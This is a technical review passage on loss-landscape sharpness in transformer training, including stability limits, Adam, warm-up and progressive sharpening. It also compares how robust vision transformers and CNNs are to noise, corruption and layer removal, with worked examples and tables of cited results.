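Chopra and colleagues built a fine-tuning method, GRACE, on this observation. It keeps the original CLIP weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It perturbs the weights in harmful directions, with more freedom in the layers where estimated curvature is highest. It also trains on adversarial images and penalises differences between the features of clean images, attacked images and images seen through perturbed weights. The table compares GRACE with ordinary fine-tuning; WiSE-FT, which keeps the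 weights near their pre-trained values; and TeCoA, a form of adversarial training. The attacks may change each pixel by up to 4/255. The shifted images are new photographs, sketches and artistic renderings of ImageNet classes.

| CLIP ViT-B/32 after fine-tuning | Largest eigenvalue, relative to ordinary fine-tuning | ImageNet (%) | Shifted images (%) | ImageNet under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
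| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.00 | 74.9 | 56.0 | 0.0 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.94 | 70.2 | 56.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 0.51 | 52.5 | 37.2 | 24.4 |
| GRACE | 0.46 | 74.2 | 54.4 | 25.4 |

The eigenvalues appear here as ratios because the paper's table and its prose differ by a factor of ten on their absolute size.

Chopra and colleagues say WiSE-FT fails under attack because its minimum is sharp. Their comparison can't establish that, because TeCoA and GRACE were trained on attacked images and WiSE-FT was not. TeCoA also had about half the curvature of ordinary fine-tuning but did far worse on clean and shifted images, so flatness alone did not preserve accuracy.

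Their ablation is more informative about curvature. It scores each model by averaging its accuracy under attack and its accuracy on naturally difficult photographs. Perturbing the weights without regard to each layer's curvature gave a score of 17.2, and adjusting the perturbation to the curvature raised this to 22.2. Adversarial training with the same kind of small added matrices, but without weight perturbation, scored 22.5, but its clean accuracy was only 60.0%, against 72.5% for the curvature-adjusted version. The curvature-based step thus mainly helped the model lose much less clean accuracy while gaining resistance to attack. These tests cover adversarial changes and shifts in image style, but not random noise.

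## Why transformer training is sensitive and ends in sharp regions

In the ImageNet experiments, changing the weight decay moved a vision transformer's largest Hessian eigenvalue about as much as switching to a ResNet did. The sharpness of the final weights therefore depends heavily on how the model is trained. The learning rate, which the optimiser multiplies by the gradient to get each step, affects sharpness most directly, because training can only settle where the curvature is low enough for that learning rate.

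### The largest stable step

Take a loss with a single weight, $L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, whose curvature is $h$. The gradient is $hw$, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta h w = (1 - \eta h)\,w .$$

The weight converges to the minimum only if $|1 - \eta h| < 1$, which means $\eta < 2/h$. With $h = 10$, the limit is 0.2. At $\eta = 0.15$, every step multiplies $w$ by $-0.5$, so a weight that starts at 1 moves to $-0.5$, $0.25$ and then $-0.125$. At $\eta = 0.25$, the factor is $-1.5$, so the same weight moves to $-1.5$, $2.25$ and then $-3.375$, and the loss climbs from 5 to about 57 in three steps.

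With many weights, the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate for all of them to $2/\lambda_{\max}$, so a few very sharp directions can slow down the whole run. Suppose a second direction has a curvature of only 0.1. At a learning rate of $\eta = 0.19$, just inside the limit, each step shortens the remaining distance in that direction by 1.9%, so halving it takes 36 steps.

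The loss of a real network is not quadratic, and a step above the limit need not end in disaster. Often the loss rises, the weights leave the basin and training settles somewhere flatter. The two-weight network $f(x) = uvx$, whose minima are the pairs with $uv = 1$, shows how this can happen. With $r = uv - 1$ for the error, one step of gradient descent gives

$$u_{\text{new}}^2 - v_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - \eta^2 r^2)\,(u^2 - v^2).$$

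With tiny steps the factor is practically 1, and the imbalance between $u$ and $v$ persists. But the minimum at $(10, 0.1)$ has a curvature of 100, so it is unstable for any learning rate above 0.02. At such a rate, the error near this minimum grows from step to step, and every overshoot narrows the gap between $u^2$ and $v^2$ (unless $\eta r$ becomes too large). Minima with a smaller gap are flatter, and the run can only settle at one where $u^2 + v^2$ is below $2/\eta$.

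### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Large steps push training towards flat regions, but it still ends in sharp ones, partly because fitting the data tends to raise the curvature until it meets the limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) established this, according to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026). With a constant learning rate $\eta$, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian usually falls at first and then climbs steadily, which is called *progressive sharpening*. At the *edge of stability*, when the eigenvalue reaches about $2/\eta$, it stops climbing and oscillates around that value, although the quadratic analysis predicts divergence.

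The two-weight network also sharpens as it learns. If training starts at $(0.1, 0.1)$ and takes small steps, the two weights keep a shared value $a$, and the largest eigenvalue is $a^2 + |2a^2 - 1|$. This eigenvalue falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.5 when $a^2$ reaches one half, then climbs to 2 at the minimum. The weights have to grow to produce an output of 1, and a larger weight in one layer makes the output more sensitive to the weight in the other. Large networks may sharpen for other reasons as well.

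Kalra and colleagues measured the effect in a four-layer network without attention, trained on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.03, which puts the limit at about 67. When every step used the full training set, the largest eigenvalue rose to the limit and then tended to oscillate slightly above it.

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth raises the limit on sharpness tenfold, so a finished network's sharpness depends partly on the learning rate used to train it. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness and learning rate are also correlated across finished models.

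### What Adam and warm-up change

Most transformers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the diagonal matrix $P$ holds these estimates, the curvature of the *preconditioned Hessian* $P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2}$ limits the learning rate, rather than the curvature of $H$. Suppose $H$ has curvatures of 100 and 1 along two weights, and the estimates in $P$ are 50 and 0.5. The preconditioned curvature is then 2 in both directions. Without momentum, the learning rate limit rises from 0.02 to 1, and both weights approach the minimum at the same rate.

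Adam also averages gradients over time with a momentum parameter $\beta_1$. For a version with weight decay of strength $\gamma$, Kalra and colleagues derive the limit

$$\lambda_{\max}\big(P^{-1/2} H P^{-1/2}\big) = \left(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\right)\frac{1 + \beta_1}{1 - \beta_1}.$$

With the common setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the last factor is 19. The weight decay has little effect here, because $2/\eta$ is usually in the thousands and $\gamma$ is around 0.1. The estimates in $P$ can be large where the curvature is large, so Adam puts no fixed limit on the ordinary largest eigenvalue. Some of the eigenvalue gap that Chen and colleagues found may therefore come from training the ViT with a version of Adam and the ResNet with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

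Transformers usually also need *warm-up*, an initial period in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 93 and 170 million parameters using a warm-up that was too short, at 16 steps. The loss spiked around the end of the warm-up and then stalled, with higher spikes at higher learning rates. The largest eigenvalue was very low at the random starting weights, rose sharply after the first update and then fell steeply.

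Their explanation is that early training passes through a sharp region, where only a small learning rate is stable. This explanation also accounts for the stall, because the guaranteed drop in loss per step shrinks to zero as the learning rate approaches the stability limit. If the explanation is right, a higher peak learning rate should need a longer warm-up. The best warm-up length grew in proportion to the peak between about 0.0005 and 0.004, but it was 1,024 steps at both 0.004 and 0.008.

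The eigenvalues and loss curves are measurements, but it is less certain which drives the other. Kalra and colleagues also saw the preconditioned sharpness fall during warm-up in a transformer of about 100 million parameters, but they attribute the fall to the rising learning rate, which lowers the maximum sharpness at which training is stable. On Zhou's account, warm-up keeps the learning rate low until the landscape has flattened. Measuring the sharpness of a run that stays at a very small learning rate would help to separate the two explanations.

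### How attention can add curvature

The effects above also occur in other networks. Attention adds a product of two weight matrices followed by an exponential. For two tokens with vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, changing the query matrix by $\Delta W_Q$ changes the score between them by $x_i^\top \Delta W_Q W_K^\top x_j / \sqrt{d_k}$. The effect of changing the query weights is therefore proportional to the size of the key weights, and vice versa. Doubling $W_K$ doubles the slope of the scores with respect to $W_Q$ and quadruples the curvature that comes from the square of that slope.

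Softmax can magnify the change. Let a token with query $q$ attend to two tokens with keys $\kappa$ and $-\kappa$. Ignoring the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$, the attention weight on the first token is $1/(1 + e^{-2q\kappa})$. Now move $q$ from $-0.1$ to $0.1$:

| Size of the keys $\kappa$ | Weight on the first token before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The same change in $q$ barely shifts the output when the keys are small, but makes the token attend to its other neighbour when they are large. Large scores make the landscape steep only in places, because the slope of a softmax weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is at most a quarter and close to zero once $a$ is near 0 or 1. The loss surface then has flat regions with steep drops between them, and the gradient in a flat region gives almost no information about where the drop is.

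This algebra describes what attention can do, but training may not produce weights large enough for it to matter. In the ViT that Chen and colleagues measured, the attention layers had lower curvature than the two-layer networks beside them, and removing the softmax made the minimum sharper.

There is better evidence that attention matters when training becomes unstable. The standard measure of how widely a token spreads its attention is the entropy $-\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$, which equals $\ln N$ when the token attends equally to all $N$ tokens and zero when it attends to only one. In *entropy collapse*, this value falls very low during training, so that most tokens sit on the shelves just described. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) first saw this in vision transformers on ImageNet, then looked for it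 in speech recognition, machine translation and language modelling. They conclude that it is "a common symptom accompanying instability" in all these settings.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a fix, σReparam, which changes how the network parametrises its weight matrices. A simplified recipe built on it worked with a variant of SGD, and without warm-up, weight decay or the layer normalisation that usually comes before each layer. That training worked without so many of the usual safeguards suggests that the scale of the weights is close to the root of the problem. It doesn't show that low attention entropy makes training unstable, since large weights could cause both the low entropy and the instability.

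### An early experiment that took attention out

Before most of this work, researchers asked why SGD trains transformers poorly when it works well for convolutional networks. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) looked for the answer in gradient noise. They kept a network at its starting weights and measured how far each batch's gradient was from the full dataset's gradient.

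For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, these distances clustered around their mean. For BERT, a transformer language model, some batches gave gradients far larger than average, and the estimated variance had not converged even with nearly ten million samples. Zhang and colleagues call noise *heavy-tailed* if its variance is infinite (or, in practice, too large to be useful). Such noise can make SGD fail even where the curvature alone would allow stable training. For example, on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, gradient descent without noise is stable at every learning rate below 2, but noise of infinite variance makes the expected squared gradient infinite after a single step, for any learning rate chosen in advance.

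One remedy is *clipping*, which shortens any gradient above a set length. Clipping made SGD faster on BERT but left it well behind Adam. A version that clips each weight's update separately, using a threshold that adapts during training, slightly outperformed Adam. On the largest BERT model, its validation loss was 1.413, compared with 1.432 for Adam.

ResNet-50 and BERT differ in their data as well as their architecture, so Zhang and colleagues ran a control. They removed the self-attention from BERT's blocks, and separately replaced the text input with random Gaussian vectors:

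| | Wikipedia text | Gaussian input |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | heavy-tailed | heavy-tailed |
| Without attention | heavy-tailed | close to Gaussian |

Either attention or text alone was enough to produce heavy-tailed gradient noise, so attention can make gradients erratic even when the data isn't language. This explains why transformers need a cautious optimiser. The experiment did not measure the Hessian, so it doesn't show how sharp a region that optimiser will end up in.

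### Curvature in a seven-billion-parameter model

Until recently, researchers could hardly measure how sharp the loss is where large language models finish training. Finding the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures sharpness, takes repeated multiplications by the Hessian, and the fast attention code used in large-scale training often lacks the second derivatives needed for them. Kalra and colleagues say that most earlier studies went no further than models of around 10 million parameters.

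They inverted the stability limit to get a measure of sharpness that takes less compute. For the update direction $\Delta w$ that the optimiser proposes, $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which a step in that direction would raise the loss, and the *critical sharpness* is $\lambda_c = 2/\eta_c$. To find $\eta_c$, they double or halve a guess until the loss after the step crosses its current value, then narrow the interval by bisection. This usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

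Critical sharpness is not the largest eigenvalue. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic, it equals an average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, weighted by the squared component $c_i^2$ of the gradient along each eigenvector:

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\sum_i c_i^2 \lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2} \le \lambda_{\max} .$$

If a tenth of the gradient's squared length lies in a direction of curvature 100 and the rest in directions of curvature 1, the critical sharpness is 10.9. Critical sharpness can therefore be low even when the landscape has a very sharp direction, if the optimiser is not moving in that direction. Kalra and colleagues could compute both critical sharpness and preconditioned sharpness for the transformer of about 100 million parameters. There, critical sharpness followed preconditioned sharpness closely, and both rose when the learning rate fell at the end of training.

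Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Its developers had trained it on 4 trillion tokens while the learning rate fell towards a tenth of its peak, and then on another 50 billion tokens of selected text while the rate fell to zero. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start and then rose through both stages. This is a direct but approximate measurement of progressive sharpening in a large transformer. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than those of the original training, and they rebuilt Adam's running estimates because they did not have the originals.

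The rise in sharpness is also expected from the stability limit, because that limit rises as the learning rate falls. The OLMo-2 result is therefore not evidence that transformers sharpen more than other networks would under the same schedule. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, improved throughout, so the sharpening did no obvious harm.

Even for fixed weights, sharpness depends on the data. Kalra and colleagues computed updates from mixtures of mathematical and general web text, then measured how large a step would start to raise the loss on each kind of text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on web text was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. With around 70% web text, the differences nearly vanished. A weight change that is harmless for one dataset can therefore be damaging for another, and a single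 sharpness value computed on the training set is not enough to detect this.

### Flattening when the learning rate stays constant

Zhou and colleagues describe early training as a move from sharp to flat regions, "contrary to the progressive sharpening phenomenon". This only partly conflicts with the OLMo-2 results, where critical sharpness also fell early on and its long rise came while the learning rate was falling. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues held the learning rate constant after warm-up, so the limit it sets on sharpness never rose.

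Later in training, batch size affected the shape of the basin. After 20,480 steps in Zhou's comparison, the model trained with batches of 7.8 million tokens was in a deeper, narrower basin than the one trained with batches of 0.49 million, and it had lower validation loss. Keskar and colleagues had also found sharper minima with large batches, but worse test results. The two findings are compatible because Zhou's large-batch model was trained on sixteen times as much text as the small-batch one.

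Zhou and colleagues measured width by plotting the loss along one random direction, with steps of the same length at every stage of training. This measure can be misleading because, in a network with normalisation layers, weights that grow during training can widen the plot without changing the network's predictions.

They explain the trade-off with a theorem about the balance between loss and noise. Let $L_i$ be the loss at the bottom of basin $i$ and $H_i$ the Hessian there. In their model, training ends up in that basin with a probability proportional to

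$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{L_i}{\tau} - \frac{1}{2}\ln\det H_i\right), \qquad \tau \propto \frac{\eta}{B},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\tau$ the strength of the gradient noise. Compare a deep, sharp basin, with a loss of 2.0 and $\ln\det H = 10$, to a shallow, flat one, with a loss of 2.1 and $\ln\det H = 4$. At $\tau = 0.01$ the deep basin is about 1,100 times as likely. At $\tau = 0.1$ the flat one is about 7 times as likely.

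The theorem assumes vanishingly small steps and noise of a convenient shape with finite variance. The heavy tails in BERT cast doubt on the assumption about noise, but the theorem's main prediction agreed with a test. If only $\eta/B$ matters, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth should have the same effect as making the batch sixteen times larger. The two loss curves were nearly identical, and a run with a quarter of the learning rate and four times the batch size gave nearly the same curve. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter without changing the batch gave a different one. These results support the role of $\eta/B$ in reducing the loss but don't test the theorem's claim about flatness.

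Most large runs lower the learning rate late in training. This could lead to sharper regions because it raises the stability limit and weakens the noise that pushes training toward wide basins.

### Noise that leads to sharper minima

Gradient noise can favour sharp regions instead of flat ones, an exception that may matter for language. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a model in which SGD favours a sharp minimum although flatter ones fit equally well. The network is a chain of weight matrices without activation functions, and the labels contain random noise. Many sets of weights reach the lowest possible loss, and according to earlier theory, SGD with a small learning rate selects the set whose gradients vary least between batches.

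Low fluctuation and flatness are different things. Let $f_j$ be the network's $j$-th output and $\sigma_j^2$ the variance of the noise in its label, independent across outputs. For squared loss near a minimum,

$$\operatorname{tr}(H) \approx \sum_j \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_w f_j\|^2, \qquad \text{fluctuation} \approx \sum_j \sigma_j^2\, \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_w f_j\|^2 .$$

If all the labels are equally noisy, the two sums are proportional, and the solution with the least fluctuation is also the flattest. If some labels are noisier than others, SGD can reduce the fluctuation by making the outputs with clean labels much more sensitive to the weights, because their sensitivity adds little to the fluctuation.

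In a small example, two layers must reproduce two independent inputs of variance 1. The label noise has standard deviation 1 for the first output and $\sigma$ for the second. The flattest solution has a Hessian trace of 8 for any $\sigma$.

| $\sigma$ | Trace at the solution SGD selects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 18.7 |
| 100 | 145.7 |

At $\sigma = 10$ the selected network multiplies the first input by 0.38 in one layer and by 2.67 in the next. These factors are unbalanced, like the weights $(10, 0.1)$ of the two-weight network, but here the noise causes the imbalance and the starting point has no influence on it.

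Xu and colleagues confirmed in simulations that unequal noise sharpens linear networks, and that the sharpening stops when full-batch gradient descent replaces SGD. They then trained a toy transformer with one attention layer on artificial sequences of four tokens. It became sharper when one output had a hundred times the noise of the others than when all outputs had the higher noise level. The sharper run had less noise in total, so the imbalance must have caused the sharpening.

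The explanation for real language models is conjecture. Xu and colleagues point out that words such as "the" are easy to predict from their context, while nouns and verbs are not, so label noise in next-word prediction is very unequal. They write that this "could provide a theoretical explanation" for sharpening in transformers, but they did not test it on text. Their theory also does not cover the edge of stability, and it assumes SGD with small steps, whereas language models train with Adam. If the conjecture holds, some of the sharpness of language models comes from differences in how predictable words are, and a network without attention would acquire it as well.

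## How well transformers withstand noisy images and text

Chen and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 from scratch without SAM, and it kept slightly less of its accuracy on corrupted images than a ResNet did. Transformers' reputation for robustness comes mostly from models pretrained on much larger image collections.

### Corrupted images after pre-training

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues tested how strongly the pre-training data affect robustness. They used published ViTs with 86 to 632 million weights and published ResNets with 23 to 965 million. The developers had pre-trained most of these models in three versions, one each on ImageNet (about 1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) and JFT-300M (about 300 million), and had fine-tuned every version on ImageNet. The table compares ViT-L/16, which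 has 307 million weights, with ResNet-101x3, which is three times the usual width and has 401 million.

| Pre-training data | ViT-L/16, ImageNet (%) | ViT-L/16, ImageNet-C (%) | ResNet-101x3, ImageNet (%) | ResNet-101x3, ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.5 | 49.3 | 80.3 | 53.4 |
| ImageNet-21k | 85.1 | 70.0 | 84.5 | 63.1 |
| JFT-300M | 87.1 | 76.1 | 86.3 | 69.2 |

When pre-trained on ImageNet alone, the ViT scored four points lower than the ResNet on corrupted images. With either of the larger datasets, it scored seven points higher, although its lead on clean images was less than one point. Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that ViTs are at least as robust as ResNets when pre-trained on enough data, and less robust otherwise.

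The smaller models fit the second half of that conclusion less well. Trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 had nearly the same clean accuracy (77.9% and 78.0%), but the ViT, which had about twice as many weights, scored two points higher on ImageNet-C. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k still made a large difference at this size. ViT-B/16 then scored 65.8% on ImageNet-C, while ResNet-50x3, which had equal clean accuracy and more than twice as many weights, scored 59.9%.

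*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Sayak Paul and Pin-Yu Chen, 2021) compared ViTs with BiT, a family of enlarged ResNets with similar pre-training. ViT-L/16 had a mean corruption error of 45.5%, against 58.3% for BiT's 101x3 model. The models' accuracies on individual corruptions at the highest severity, averaged here by group, show how much of this advantage applies to noise in the strict sense.

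| Corruptions | ViT-B/16 (%) | ViT-L/16 (%) | BiT 50x3 (%) | BiT 101x3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.0 | 40.4 | 36.8 | 37.0 |
| Blur | 35.9 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 31.4 |
| Weather | 51.5 | 56.7 | 42.5 | 42.9 |
| Digital | 43.3 | 50.6 | 38.8 | 39.4 |

ViT-B/16 beat both BiT models on blur, weather and digital corruptions, but was about 12 points behind them on noise. On each of the three noise corruptions, it did worse than every BiT model in the study, including one with only 26 million weights. ViT-L/16 led in all four groups, though its lead was smallest on noise. That lead was larger at milder severities. Averaged over all five severities, its error rate under Gaussian noise was 35.1%, compared with 44.5% for BiT 101x3. A ViT's good average on ImageNet-C may therefore come mainly from its results on blur and weather corruptions, and a base-size ViT can be weak against heavy pixel noise.

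Paul and Chen also report that the ViT has a "smoother loss landscape". They attacked 100 images step by step and found that the ViT's loss rose more slowly than BiT's. They kept the weights fixed, so this result measures sensitivity to the input, not the flatness of the minimum, and does not contradict the finding that ViTs can end at sharp minima.

### Removing a layer

Bhojanapalli and colleagues also changed the networks themselves. Because a transformer layer adds its output to its input,

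$$x_{\text{out}} = x + F(x),$$

the network still works if we delete $F$ and pass $x$ straight on. They deleted one layer or one whole block at a time from trained ViTs, without any retraining. Apart from the first block, they could remove any single block without substantially lowering accuracy, which agrees with earlier results for ResNets. Removing several blocks lowered accuracy gradually. Losing attention layers hurt more than losing the same number of two-layer networks, the reverse of what they had seen in language models.

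This seems hard to square with a sharp minimum, since deleting a layer changes millions of weights at once. But sharpness measures the effect of small changes in random or harmful directions, while deletion is one particular large change. A block can contain large terms that nearly cancel, so that removing all of them does little and disturbing one of them does a lot. Suppose a block receives the input 1 and adds $100v_1 + 100v_2$ to it, with $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = -0.999$:

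| Change | Distance moved in weight space | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.1 |
| Delete the block ($v_1 = v_2 = 0$) | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| Raise $v_1$ to 1.01 | 0.01 | 2.1 |

The smaller change does ten times as much damage, and real ViTs may behave similarly. Chen and colleagues found that random weight noise wiped out nearly everything a ViT-B/16 had learned from ImageNet. Yet in the removal experiments, ViTs trained only on ImageNet tolerated the loss of a layer better than those pre-trained on larger datasets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the pre-trained models make fuller use of their layers. Tolerance of layer removal therefore reflects redundancy between layers, and it can occur without a flat minimum or robustness to corrupted images.

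### How much of the gap is the training recipe

ViT and BiT were pre-trained on the same data, but the ViTs were trained with Adam and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, while the BiT models were trained with SGD and no dropout. A difference in robustness could come from these choices instead of the architecture.

Recipes alone can make a large difference. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, tested 1,174 public image models on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of 20% to 44% of the full brightness range. Their results include several versions of ViT-B/16 with the same patch size and the same input size of 224 by 224 pixels:

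| Training of ViT-B/16 | Clean (%) | With noise (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with SAM | 80.2 | 57.1 | 71 |
| ImageNet with AugReg | 79.2 | 62.2 | 79 |
| ImageNet-21k, original recipe | 81.8 | 60.9 | 74 |
| ImageNet-21k with AugReg | 84.5 | 71.2 | 84 |
| ImageNet-21k with a later AugReg recipe | 85.1 | 74.5 | 88 |

AugReg is a training recipe with stronger augmentation and regularisation. Accuracy on noisy images differs by 17 points between the worst and the best of these models, although they share the same architecture. Augmentation could make up for a smaller training set, since the AugReg model trained on ImageNet alone did better under noise than the original model pre-trained on about ten times as many images.

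The first two rows are also relevant to sharpness. Chen and colleagues found much higher peak curvature in a strongly augmented ViT-B/16 than in a SAM-trained one. Kim and colleagues did not measure curvature, but if their two models follow the same pattern, noise reduced the sharper model's accuracy by 17 points and the flatter model's by 23.

To compare the architectures fairly, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained transformers and convolutional networks in a unified setup. The transformers' supposed advantage against adversarial attacks disappeared once the convolutional networks adopted the transformers' training recipes. The transformers still performed better on out-of-distribution data, which included ImageNet-C. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the self-attention-like architecture.

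*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes the explanation that attention makes transformers more robust. Transformers also differ from ResNets by cutting the image into patches, combining information over larger areas and having fewer activation and normalisation layers. Adding these features to convolutional networks made them more robust without any attention.

*An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows much of its design from transformers. ConvNeXt was as robust as the best transformers of the time, and sometimes more so, and the paper found "no clear winner".

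Some evidence suggests that attention makes image models more robust. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes a method that turns some layers of a trained convolutional network into attention layers. A converted ResNet-101 matched or beat an unconverted ResNet-200 on ImageNet-C and two other robustness tests, although it was less accurate on clean images. The extra training involved in the conversion may account for part of the gain.

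Results are mixed for disturbances other than pixel noise, even between modern designs. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) uses computer-generated scenes to compare ConvNeXt with Swin, a transformer that computes attention within local windows, with similar training recipes for both. ConvNeXt coped better with changes of scale and pose, while Swin coped better with partly hidden objects. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023), ConvNeXt was also less affected than a ViT by changes of scale, position and resolution.

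Transformers still handle corrupted images better than an ordinary ResNet when the training is matched, but they have no consistent advantage over a convolutional network with a modern design.

### Design choices that help against Gaussian noise

Kim and colleagues looked for design details that make a model resistant to noise. They recommend larger patches (or larger first-layer filters in a convolutional network), smaller input images, average pooling instead of max pooling, and ViTs trained on labelled images instead of CLIP models.

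The argument for large patches and filters is that averaging cancels independent noise. Suppose the first layer averages $k \times k$ pixels, each carrying independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Every pixel has the weight $1/k^2$, so the variance of the noise in the result is

$$k^2 \cdot \frac{1}{k^4} \cdot \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{k^2}.$$

Increasing the patch size from 16 by 16 pixels to 32 by 32 should cut the noise variance to a quarter. Kim and colleagues prove the same rate for any filter that suppresses fine detail strongly enough. But a ViT's first layer has hundreds of learned filters, and those that pick out fine detail may not satisfy this condition.

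Their own figures for ViTs support the recommendation only weakly. To measure robustness, Kim and colleagues ranked all 1,174 models by accuracy before and after adding noise, and counted how many places each model rose or fell:

| AugReg model | Clean (%) | With noise (%) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.2 | 62.2 | up 375 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 74.9 | 58.4 | up 506 |
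| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k | 84.5 | 71.2 | up 65 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet-21k | 80.7 | 65.3 | up 327 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the models with larger and smaller patches both lost about 17 points of accuracy under noise, and after pre-training on ImageNet-21k the model with larger patches lost more (15.4 points against 13.3). The models with larger patches look far more robust by rank, but a model that starts near the bottom of the ranking has many places to gain and few to lose. In all seven pairs of ViTs trained on labelled data that differ only in having patches of 16 or 32 pixels, the one with smaller patches was more accurate on noisy images. A better argument for large filters comes from a controlled experiment in which Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with filters of different sizes on five small datasets and found that larger filters raised accuracy under noise.

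The evidence that smaller images reduce the harm from noise is stronger. Shrinking a noisy image from 384 to 224 pixels a side by averaging pixels cuts the noise variance in each pixel to about a third. In all 12 pairs of ViTs in the main comparison that differ only in resolution, the high-resolution model was more accurate on clean images but lost more accuracy to noise. Noise reduced the original ViT-B/16's accuracy from 84.2% to 54.9% at 384 pixels, and from 81.8% to 60.9% at 224.

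Pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values into one, matter mainly for ResNets. If four equal values have independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, their average has an expected squared error of $0.25\sigma^2$. Their maximum has an expected squared error of $1.55\sigma^2$ and is too high by about $1.03\sigma$ on average, because it is the value that the noise raised most. When Kim and colleagues replaced the max pooling near the input of ResNet-50 with average pooling, test accuracy under noise rose by 0.7 to 15.8 points on all five datasets. A standard ViT has no max pooling near its input, which may account for some of its advantage over an ordinary ResNet.

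Kim and colleagues trace CLIP models' poor handling of noise to the way pixels are normalized before they enter the network. Image models usually subtract a fixed mean from each pixel and divide by a fixed standard deviation $s$, so noise $\eta$ in the image becomes $\eta/s$ at the network's input. CLIP uses values of $s$ around 0.26, and many other ViTs use 0.5, so the same noise reaches a CLIP network up to 1.91 times as large. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's original CLIP model on photographs of pets, switching to the other ViTs' constants raised its accuracy on noisy test images from 70.2% to 77.3%. For a ViT pre-trained on labelled ImageNet photographs, the same switch added only one percentage point.

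The scaling can't be the whole explanation, because dividing by $s$ enlarges the picture as much as the noise. Kim and colleagues prove their bound on sensitivity for a fixed network as the constants change, but training can adapt the weights to either scale. Still, the experiment shows that a choice outside the architecture can change how robust a transformer appears.

### Five kinds of attention

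If attention itself helps, how it distributes its weights might matter. In *Your Attention Matters*, Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained small ViTs with five versions of attention on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes). The five versions performed almost the same under Gaussian noise, so the researchers switched to artificial fog.

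*Doubly stochastic attention* was the best version overall. Softmax makes the weights that each token assigns sum to one, but a single token can still receive a large weight from every other token. Doubly stochastic attention also makes the weights that each token receives sum to one, by repeatedly dividing every row of the attention matrix by its sum and then every column by its sum. This limits the total weight on any one patch, which could help if that patch is corrupted, although Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues did not test this mechanism separately.

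They trained and tested with and without fog. Their main measure is relative accuracy, a model's accuracy in the given condition as a percentage of its accuracy without any fog:

| Dataset | Fog in testing only: softmax | Fog in testing only: doubly stochastic | Fog in training and testing: softmax | Fog in training and testing: doubly stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 92.0 | 95.5 |
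| CIFAR-100 | 51.5 | 49.0 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| Imagenette | 81.8 | 84.3 | 94.8 | 99.9 |

When the training images were foggy, with or without fog in testing, doubly stochastic attention had a higher accuracy relative to its fog-free accuracy than the next best version, by 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But robustness to unexpected corruption is tested by adding fog only to the test images, and in that condition it led on two of the three datasets. On CIFAR-100, softmax attention had higher absolute accuracy in every condition, including 52% against 48.5% when both training and test images were foggy. Doubly stochastic attention has the better relative score in that case because its accuracy without fog was lower, at 59.2% against 65%.

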